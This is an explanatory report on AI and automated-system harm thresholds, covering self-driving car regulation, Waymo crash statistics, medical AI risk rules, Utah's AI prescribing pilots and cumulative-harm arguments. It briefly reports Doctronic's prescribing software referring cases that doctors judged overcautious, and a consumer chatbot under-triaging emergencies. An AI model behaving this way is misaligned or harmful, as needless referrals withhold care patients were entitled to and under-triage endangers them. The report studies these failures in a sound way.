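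The EU uses the same phrase for something closer to positive risk balance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A vehicle exactly as safe as manual driving would pass this test, but the 18-year-old fleet would probably fail it.

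Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The "careful and competent" standard resembles the legal test for careless driving, which compares a driver's conduct with that of a competent and careful driver. It is therefore better suited to judging particular manoeuvres than to calculating crash rates. In June 2025 the government said it intended to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

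Whether an automated vehicle counts as safer than a human driver can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles, and that drunk, distracted or reckless drivers cover 10% of the miles but cause 8 of the crashes. Everyone else has 12 crashes in 90 million miles, or about 13 per 100 million. An automated vehicle with 15 serious crashes per 100 million miles is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful ones.

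The new UN rules combine two of these criteria. The January draft required the vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no single numerical pass mark in the draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

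Manufacturers also choose how to apply the comparison with a careful driver. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain their method, but no method is presumed better than another. A British proposal from May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes two methods. A manufacturer could compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver or assess whether the vehicle behaves as a careful driver would. The two methods could give different results for a car that drove too fast past a school but braked quickly enough to avoid a child.

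The rules have not taken full effect. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026) in two legal forms. One is a global technical regulation, which each country has to put into effect through its own lawmaking. The other is draft UN Regulation No. 185, on vehicle approval. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of that draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the guidance for a meeting in November 2026.

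### The EU's numerical target

The EU regulation's only numerical target is in a footnote, which suggests that manufacturers could aim for one death per 10 million hours of operation when they introduce a vehicle. The figure is "indicative", and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 without changing the footnote. It opened the way to unlimited sales of cars that park themselves, whereas driverless vehicles had previously been limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each type.

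The target is set per hour, so it allows a slow city taxi more deaths per mile than a car on a motorway. At an average of 30 miles per hour, one death per 10 million hours is one per 300 million miles. Koopman and Widen cite about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK. The target would then be about four times as strict as the American average and one and a half times as strict as the British one. At 15 miles per hour, it would allow one death per 150 million miles, which is worse than the British average.

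The aviation total is also one per 10 million hours, but the two figures aren't equivalent. The aviation figure counts accidents, each of which may kill hundreds of people, and includes only those caused by aircraft systems.

The EU regulation sets more specific requirements for particular situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car parking itself may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone who crosses its path. A manufacturer may depart from some of these figures if it documents why the vehicle is still safe enough. An inspector can check such requirements on a test track, but cannot check a rate of one death per 10 million hours that way.

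Each manufacturer of automated vehicles has to define its own acceptance criteria for overall risk. It must take into account accident data where they exist, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. By contrast, Özcan found in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and developers have to show that they meet it.

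### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, regularly compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The human rate is for the average driver of a passenger vehicle in the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo adjusts it to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved.

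The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are approximate and account only for random variation in Waymo's count.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
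| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

Earlier peer-reviewed research by Waymo staff found much the same over 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 92%, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists by 82%. The company has an interest in the result, but US law requires it to report these crashes, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

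Errors in the human benchmark could affect the comparison more than chance does. About a third of human drivers' injury crashes never enter police records. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for all injuries but not in its figure for serious injuries, so the serious-injury comparison probably understates its advantage.

Comparisons with human drivers are biased in Waymo's favour because its cars are new, while the average driver's car is older and has fewer safety features. An insurance study of 25 million miles, which Waymo cites and which was still under peer review, suggests that the difference in cars explains little of the difference in injury claims. In the study, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

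Waymo's crash record is strong evidence of a positive risk balance for injuries. It can't directly show that Waymo drives as safely as a careful and competent person, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. But careful drivers would have fewer serious crashes per mile than Waymo only if their rate were below about a twentieth of the average, which seems unlikely.

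A limit set relative to human drivers also depends heavily on location. After adjustment for where Waymo drives, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car that only had to match local drivers could have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix.

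This evidence doesn't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. At the US average, human drivers would cause about 3.7 deaths over 271.3 million miles, although that average includes freeways and rural roads. A fleet with the same death rate would still have about a 12% chance of being involved in one death or none. Deaths may also fall less than injuries if driverless cars prevent many low-speed crashes but few high-speed ones.

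Waymo gathered indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The simulations suggest that the software handles the situations in which human drivers kill people, but they can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that it might introduce. Koopman and Widen worry in particular about a faulty update that causes many severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. Years of good results from earlier versions wouldn't rule that out.

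### When a good average hides concentrated risk

Koopman accepts that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but argues that this isn't enough. He imagines that every car in the United States becomes automated and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, killed by speeding cars that ran a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this result, even with fewer deaths overall. He calls this kind of pattern a "risk hot spot".

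In a less extreme example from Goodall, quoted by Koopman and Widen, automated vehicles save 1,000 car occupants but kill 100 more pedestrians, for a net gain of 900 lives. This would satisfy the EU's definition of reasonable risk, which is based on the overall risk to occupants and others combined. The EU regulation forbids the software to prioritize the lives of people inside the vehicle over those outside, but pedestrian deaths could rise without any such priority, for instance because the sensors detect people less reliably than cars. A 2020 European Commission ethics report went further and recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before.

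Koopman doesn't think changing the severity weights solves the problem. If pedestrians' deaths counted double, Goodall's fleet would still pass, because the passengers' gain of 1,000 would exceed the pedestrians' weighted loss of 200. With any finite weight, a large enough gain for passengers can outweigh a loss to pedestrians. He instead proposes several limits, all of which the vehicle must meet. It should have a positive risk balance, drive defensively, not increase the risk to any identifiable group, follow the rules of the road, and have no unresolved defects that would justify a recall. Some of these limits would catch dangerous behaviour that crash statistics miss, such as blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus.

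Rejecting Goodall's fleet would save 100 pedestrians but let 1,000 car occupants die. Most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, so they could be safer overall with the fleet. This argument is less convincing for someone too poor to ride in the cars, who would bear the extra risk without getting the protection. Even so, a ban to protect that person would let ten times as many people die as it saved.

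Koopman's school example is a good reason to make the company fix its software, but a poor reason to return to human driving, with its 40,000 deaths a year. A regulator could keep the cars away from schools until they reliably stopped at red lights, which would preserve most of the fleet's benefit. Separate limits for vulnerable groups are easiest to defend when exceeding a limit leads to restrictions where the problem occurs. Banning the entire fleet makes sense only if the problem can't be isolated or the fleet's net benefit is small.

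Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than would be expected with human drivers, so there is no sign that the cars shifted risk onto any of those groups. The smallest significant improvement was in front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 expected with human drivers.

Waymo's published totals don't separate smaller groups such as children, road workers or wheelchair users, and seven crashes with injured pedestrians are too few to reveal a pattern among these groups. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A regulator who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to appear to differ from the human benchmark by chance, even if the cars pose the same risk as human drivers to every group. For small groups, testing the vehicle's behaviour directly may be more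 useful, for example by checking whether it recognises a wheelchair user at a crossing.

### How Waymo decides to release software

Waymo's stated goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. To assess this, it categorises possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and examines the evidence before deployment. The tests for each new version cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and how Waymo operates the service. Waymo doesn't treat its crash record as proof that a new version is safe enough to release.

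One Waymo test of driving behaviour comes close to the British and UN standard. It compares the software's collision avoidance with that of a modelled human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard. Nobody knows the crash rate of such drivers on real roads, but Waymo can make the comparison in simulation by testing the software and the model in the same situations.

Waymo also writes a safety case to check whether its release process is appropriate. Later crash data show whether the process worked. Waymo's public outline gives no numbers for the acceptance criteria, so outsiders can't tell how close a version came to failing. An EU approval authority would learn more, because the manufacturer must document its criteria and results, and the authority must verify the safety argument with spot checks and tests.

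## Thresholds in use for medical AI

Medicine has no equivalent of aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Manufacturers of medical devices, including diagnostic software, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and regulators weigh the remaining risk against the benefit. One limit for all devices would make little sense because their benefits differ so much. A 1% risk of death may be reasonable for a heart valve that patients would die without, but not for software that grades acne.

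### How a manufacturer accepts a risk

The usual procedure for setting these thresholds comes from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. It requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify them.

Suppose a company makes software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. The hazard is a missed case, which leaves the patient waiting in the ordinary queue. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung and the software misses 10% of those, it misses 2,000 cases per million X-rays. If the wait seriously injures 1 in 100 of these patients, the risk is 20 serious injuries per million X-rays.

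The company then compares this risk with its own criteria, often using a grid of severity against probability. Suppose its grid accepts serious injuries only below 10 per million. The software exceeds this limit, so the company has to reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding protective measures, and as a last resort through warnings and training. Better training data reduces the misses to 6%, which lowers the risk to 12 per million. An alert for any X-ray that has waited an hour halves the chance that a miss leads to injury, which lowers the risk to 6 per million, within the limit. The company must also check whether the changes created new risks. The new version might, for instance, flag more healthy people, which would push other patients back in the queue.

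If the alert had been impracticable, the company could still have argued that the benefits outweighed a risk of 12 per million. Without the software, the 20,000 patients in every million who have a collapsed lung would all wait in the ordinary queue, and the wait would injure 200 of them. Finally, the company judges all the device's remaining risks together and keeps collecting evidence after the device goes on sale.

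A competitor whose grid accepted up to 30 injuries per million could have sold the first version unchanged. EU medical device law narrows this freedom by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The probabilities can also be wrong, for example if a hospital uses a different type of scanner from the one the company used in its tests. If nobody can estimate a probability, the standard requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and base its decisions on those.

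### What American and European regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices by comparing them with a similar device already on the market. Some software is exempt from this review because the law doesn't count it as a device. To qualify for the exemption, the software must support a health professional, work from ordinary medical information instead of images or signals, and let the professional check the basis for its recommendation.

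In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this kind of software, known as clinical decision support. The agency had previously expected exempt software to offer several options, but it now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exemption still doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. The exemption depends on professionals to catch the software's errors, although the ear-disease study described earlier suggests that they struggle to tell good advice from bad.

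The FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" for updates to an AI device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. It can then release those changes without a new application if each version passes the agreed tests. The manufacturer proposes the limits for passing, subject to the FDA's approval. For example, the X-ray company might get permission to retrain its software on new data as long as it still misses no more than 6% of collapsed lungs.

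The EU's AI Act will add duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't set a numerical limit either.

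### Trading missed disease against false alarms

A device that estimates the chance of disease needs a cut-off for acting on the estimate. A lower cut-off misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms, so the best cut-off depends on how bad each error is.

Suppose a triage tool decides whether to send a patient to hospital, and p is the probability that the patient has an emergency. Let M be the cost of missing an emergency and F the cost of a false alarm. Sending the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and telling them to wait has an expected cost of p × M. Sending is better when

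p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/31, or about 3.2%. If it is 200 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/201, or about 0.5%.

Suppose 10,000 people use the tool and 200 have an emergency. The tool correctly puts 400 people at 25% risk, 1,200 at 5%, 2,400 at 1.25% and 6,000 at about 0.17%. The table shows the result of each possible policy, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit:

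| Who goes to hospital | False alarms | Missed emergencies | Total cost if a miss costs 30 | Total cost if a miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 25% group | 300 | 100 | 3,300 | 20,300 |
| Everyone at 5% or more | 1,440 | 40 | 2,640 | 9,440 |
| Everyone at 1.25% or more | 3,810 | 10 | 4,110 | 5,810 |
| Everyone | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

The least harmful policy sends everyone with a risk of 5% or more to the hospital if a miss has a weight of 30, and everyone with a risk of 1.25% or more if the weight is 200, as the formula predicts. The calculation assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. In practice, 3,810 needless visits could crowd the hospital and delay treatment for people with real emergencies, so each extra false alarm would do more harm than the last.

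The best cut-off may still leave the tool above an acceptable harm threshold. Suppose 1 in 100 missed emergencies leads to a death that prompt treatment would have prevented. Sending everyone at 5% or more then results in 40 deaths per million uses, and lowering the cut-off to 1.25% reduces that to 10. If the threshold is 5 deaths per million, only sending everyone would meet it, which would make the tool useless. The manufacturer would need a model that better distinguishes emergencies from minor complaints.

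### How often medical language models give harmful advice

Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark, released in December 2025, grades the severity of harmful recommendations. It uses 100 real cases, across ten specialties, in which primary care doctors consulted specialists. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. The researchers then scored the recommendations of 31 language models, counting both harmful suggestions and failures to recommend something necessary.

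The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Omissions made up 76.6% of the errors, so checking only for dangerous suggestions would have missed most errors. The best models were safer than generalist physicians. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models with doctors than to estimating an absolute harm rate, because no patient acted on the advice and cases that need a specialist are harder than average.

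The best-known test of AI advice given directly to patients examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. According to NDTV, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai published their results in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February. They presented each of 60 clinician-written cases in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether someone played down the symptoms.

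epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) covers 960 responses across 21 areas of medicine. ChatGPT recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but missed others, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. When someone played down the symptoms, the odds that the advice would change rose nearly twelvefold, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender.

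DHInsights (2026) reports that the tool also sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, so a lower cut-off for urgent care would fix the missed urgent cases but not these unneeded referrals. Some failures did resemble a badly set cut-off. In one case, the tool described the danger of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still told the patient to wait.

The 52% figure comes from cases the researchers designed to stress the tool, so it isn't a harm rate per use. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health aren't having an emergency. Estimating actual harm would also require knowing how many people follow the advice and what they would have done without it. *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) proposes estimating harm from real clinical encounters instead.

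*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses the ChatGPT Health test alongside a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues that does include a control group. About 1,300 people in Britain read medical scenarios and decided what to do, using either a language model or their usual sources. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones might do better, but the study shows that testing a model alone can overstate how much it helps patients.

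Both studies concern decisions about how urgently someone needs care. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, considers chatbots useful for lower-stakes tasks such as translating medical jargon or preparing questions for a doctor. This is another reason to set limits for individual decisions rather than for "health chatbots" as a whole.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

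Counting every injury that follows a missed diagnosis can overstate the harm the X-ray software causes. Its final version misses some collapsed lungs, and the resulting delay injures 6 patients per million, but those patients would have waited in the ordinary queue without the software too. The software makes a patient worse off only if it pushes them further back in the queue, for instance by flagging healthy people and moving them ahead.

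Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a formal measure. They compare a patient's outcome with the outcome under a default action, such as no treatment or standard care:

harm = the expected value of max(0, outcome under the default − actual outcome)

Patients who do at least as well as they would have under the default count as zero harm, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's harm.

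In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but Treatment 1 kills nobody. Half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so its counterfactual harm is 10 deaths per 100 patients. It also saves 40 who would have died, so its net gain is 30 lives, the same as Treatment 1's.

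Richens and colleagues then applied the measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how much each dose reduces symptoms and allows for variation between patients. The default was no drug, so harm meant having worse symptoms than without it. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 mg a day. Near that dose, a small increase barely improves the average benefit but sharply raises the expected harm. Lowering the dose enough to lose 0.2% of the benefit would halve the harm, and losing 2% would cut it by 90%.

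These percentages don't show how many patients a lower dose would spare, because they are relative to the harm at the original dose. The calculation also measures only symptoms, not side effects. It does show that maximising average benefit can lead a system to choose a needlessly harmful dose when a nearly equivalent one is available.

To avoid such choices, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the expected benefit, equal to the harm multiplied by a number λ (lambda). With λ at 100, the chosen dose falls to 17.3 mg a day. Penalizing harm is a good way to choose between options with similar benefits, but a large penalty can wrongly rule out an option with a much larger benefit. For example, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 for survival minus 0.1λ for harm, while leaving patients untreated scores 0.5. If Treatment 2 were the only treatment, a doctor following this rule with λ above 3 would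 withhold it, and 50 patients in 100 would die instead of 20.

There is a proof that an objective based only on outcomes can't reliably avoid harm. Under modest assumptions, for any such objective, some change in conditions would lead a system using it to choose a more harmful action with no extra benefit. The proof doesn't show how likely such a change is.

Counterfactual harm is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without treatment. A trial of either treatment in the example would find that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive treated. These results are consistent with any level of counterfactual harm from 0 to 20 deaths per 100 patients, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how a patient's two possible outcomes are related. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) recommends repeating the calculation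 with different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. A regulator who used counterfactual harm in a threshold would need to specify the default action and the range of assumptions.

### Staged autonomy in Utah

Utah limits how much an AI system may do without prior review, instead of setting a maximum harm rate. In January 2026 the state began a 12-month pilot in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. It checks the patient's identity and earlier prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled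 that it didn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes review quotas that loosen as the number of patients grows. The state has since approved similar pilots, including Legion's for psychiatric drugs (Utah Department of Commerce) and Nolla Health's for new acne prescriptions (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026).

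| Pilot | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews after issue | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure set |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | None reported |

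Doctronic's quotas are the same for every drug, although the harm from a wrong renewal varies greatly. The agreement listed 192 drugs, from vitamin C to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. If most of the first 250 patients renew low-risk drugs, the review will provide little evidence about the dangerous ones. Separate quotas for each level of potential harm would fix this.

The quotas are also too small to establish a low harm rate. If 250 renewals cause no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 without serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or 2,400 per million. Monthly sampling would also miss most individual errors. If the software made ten dangerous renewals in a month, a 5–10% sample would include, on average, at most one of them.

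TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results Utah released after five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

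Per 1,000 requests, the software therefore recommended about 65 renewals that a doctor wasn't ready to approve and made about 87 unnecessary referrals. After the first stage, those 65 would reach a pharmacy before a doctor saw them. Most would probably do no harm, since the blood tests doctors want often come back normal. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The disagreements up to then ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

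Doctronic's 91% would fail the 98% requirement in Legion's agreement. But according to slides from the State of Utah, the reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, a human doctor might fail the same test, and 98% agreement would be a poor measure of safety. A limit on the number of disagreements that could lead to serious harm would be more useful.

Doctors' organisations objected to the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after it was made, asked the state to suspend it. TechTarget quotes the board's argument that renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient and watch for side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That review is a good defence of the first stage but doesn't justify moving to the second.

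The dispute depends partly on what the software is compared with. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office used normal US renewal practice as the comparison when it considered whether the software should need access to a patient's full medical record. Doctronic's proposal says clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. If that is the realistic alternative, software that asks every patient about side effects could be safer even if it makes some mistakes. A careful doctor with the full record would be much harder to match. Patients who can't get a renewal may also run out of medicine, and the pilot hasn't yet produced robust evidence on how often it prevents this.

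The Doctronic agreement doesn't set a harm rate or number of injuries that would end the pilot, although the state can end it at any time. It also doesn't set the level of agreement required to move to the next stage. Two newer pilots, by August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay. The licensing board will choose a supervising physician for Nolla's reviews.

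In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every Doctronic renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The safety record so far therefore reflects the software and the doctors together, and the pilot has not yet shown how often patients would be harmed if the software acted alone.

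## Whether tolerance should fall as harm accumulates

Utah's pilot reduces human review as the software handles more patients. A threshold that falls with cumulative harm does the opposite, since each injury makes the limit on later harm stricter. There are four arguments for such a threshold. Past harm may be evidence that the system is more dangerous than expected. The same people may have borne the risk for long enough. Some damage grows faster than the dose that causes it. Whoever approved the system may have permitted only a limited total of harm. These arguments rest on different premises, and most of them support something other than a lower threshold.

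### Past harm as evidence

The evidential argument assumes that nobody knows the true harm rate and that past harm helps predict future harm. Both assumptions are reasonable for a new system, as long as the system and its operating conditions stay roughly the same.

The gamma-Poisson model is a standard way to do the calculation. It treats harms as independent events that happen at a constant but unknown rate. Two numbers describe the regulator's starting belief about that rate, a shape a and an exposure b, which work like an imaginary record of a harms in b uses. The expected rate is a/b at the start. After k real harms in n real uses, it becomes

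(a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose a regulator starts with a shape of 1 and an exposure of 1 million uses, which gives an expected rate of 1 per million. The system then causes 3 serious harms. If that takes 2 million uses, the expected rate rises to 4/3, or 1.33 per million. If it takes 20 million uses, the expected rate falls to 4/21, or 0.19 per million. With a threshold of 1 per million, the regulator has reason to stop the system in the first case and to keep it in the second. The chance that the true rate is above the threshold is about 65% after 2 million uses and about 1 in 700,000 after 20 million.

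A rule based only on cumulative harm, H, treats these cases the same. If it stops every system after 3 harms, a system with a true rate of 2 per million will last for about 1.5 million uses, and one that is twenty times as safe will last for about 30 million. The rule therefore penalises wide use. Harms suggest a higher rate than estimated only if they come faster than expected. In this example, three harms raise the estimate only if they happen within the first 3 million uses.

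A bad record raises the estimate of harm, but it doesn't show that the threshold should fall. The regulator compares the new estimate with the same threshold as before, and at 1.33 per million the system already fails a threshold of 1. Lowering the threshold as well would count the injuries twice, much as a lower threshold for medicine can count severity twice. A falling threshold could make up for an operator that never revises its original estimate, but revising the estimate is easy and more accurate.

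The model can mislead if harms aren't independent. If one faulty update injures three people in an afternoon, the count exaggerates the danger of ordinary use, but the incident is still strong evidence about how carefully the company tests its updates.

### Repeated risk to the same people

The fairness argument assumes that the risk keeps falling on the same people, and that there is a limit to what others may ask one person to bear, however much those others gain.

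Lazar (2018), in *Moral Sunk Costs*, tests this with a runaway trolley heading for five people. Pulling a lever either stops the trolley safely or sends it round a loop, where it hits one other person and then heads for the five again. In one version, the trolley causes only searing, temporary pain, but the same person is on the loop every time. Lazar thinks that after enough rounds, pulling the lever again is clearly wrong, and the five have to suffer the pain instead.

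The argument fits a warehouse robot that works beside the same twenty people every day, or a driverless shuttle that passes the same school. It applies less well to software that doses a diabetic patient's insulin, because the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit. It hardly applies to a robotaxi fleet that has injured 200 strangers in five cities, because each was injured only once and the next victim will probably be someone else.

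Where the argument does apply, lowering the threshold for the whole system is a clumsy remedy. Suppose a robot exposes each of the twenty warehouse workers to 1,000 risky encounters a year and each visitor to two. The fair response is to limit each worker's total risk, for example by separating the robot from the workers for part of the day. The workers' greater exposure doesn't justify a stricter limit for visitors.

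### Damage that grows faster than the dose

Another argument for lowering tolerance is that exposures can add up physically. It assumes that earlier exposure leaves a lasting effect on a person or thing, and that each further unit does more damage than the last. If damage grows with the square of the dose, the first 10 units do 100 units of damage and the next 10 do 300. Someone who tolerates the same amount of damage each time must therefore tolerate a smaller dose each time.

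Radiation is a good test because regulators have limited people's doses for decades. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), distinguishes two kinds of injury. Tissue effects, such as skin damage, don't occur until the dose passes a certain level. The argument for lowering tolerance as harm accumulates works well for these effects, because a dose that would be harmless by itself can push a person over that level.

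Radiation limits for the eye show why the period a limit covers matters. The US limit for the lens is 15 rem a year (a rem is a unit of radiation dose). The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) puts the threshold for damage at about 50 rad, or roughly 50 rem for X-rays. If doses from different years add up, a worker at the yearly limit would pass that threshold in the fourth year. Some research suggests that any dose may carry some risk of cataracts.

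The NRC assumes that cancer risk, by contrast, rises in proportion to dose, so the tenth rem adds about as much risk as the first. Scientists commonly assume somewhat less harm per unit at low doses, which gives a little support to the argument that tolerance should fall as harm accumulates, but nobody can measure the effect well because cancer is so common even without radiation exposure. The main dose limit for workers exists because of cancer, so it needs a different justification.

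The total harm from some AI errors grows faster than the number of errors. For example, each of the triage tool's false alarms does more harm when many patients arrive at once and crowd the hospital. Once the waiting room has emptied, the next false alarm does no more harm than the first, however many the tool has caused since its release. A daily limit on false alarms would deal with this better than a threshold that falls as the lifetime total rises.

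### Permission for a limited total

The argument from permission assumes that somebody with the authority to allow the harm allowed it only up to a set limit. Any harm beyond that limit is unauthorised, even if it is no worse than the harm before it.

The main US limit for radiation workers is 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year, and the limit for members of the public is 0.1 rem (1 millisievert). The workers' limit reflects how much risk society accepts from a job, not a biological threshold. When the NRC revised its rules in 1991, it set the limit so that workers' risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. The ICRP recommends a stricter limit, an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years with no more than 50 in any one year. That allows 100 millisieverts over five years, while the US limit allows 250.

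A limit of this kind gives an operator no reason to stay well below it, so for about 50 years the NRC has also required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the radiation counterpart of ALARP. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider this requirement, and in July 2026 it proposed to remove ALARA from its rules while keeping the dose limits. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA in January. Under the NRC's proposal, companies would have to take more precautions as doses approached the limits. A worker could also exceed some yearly limits if their total dose over several years stayed under a cap.

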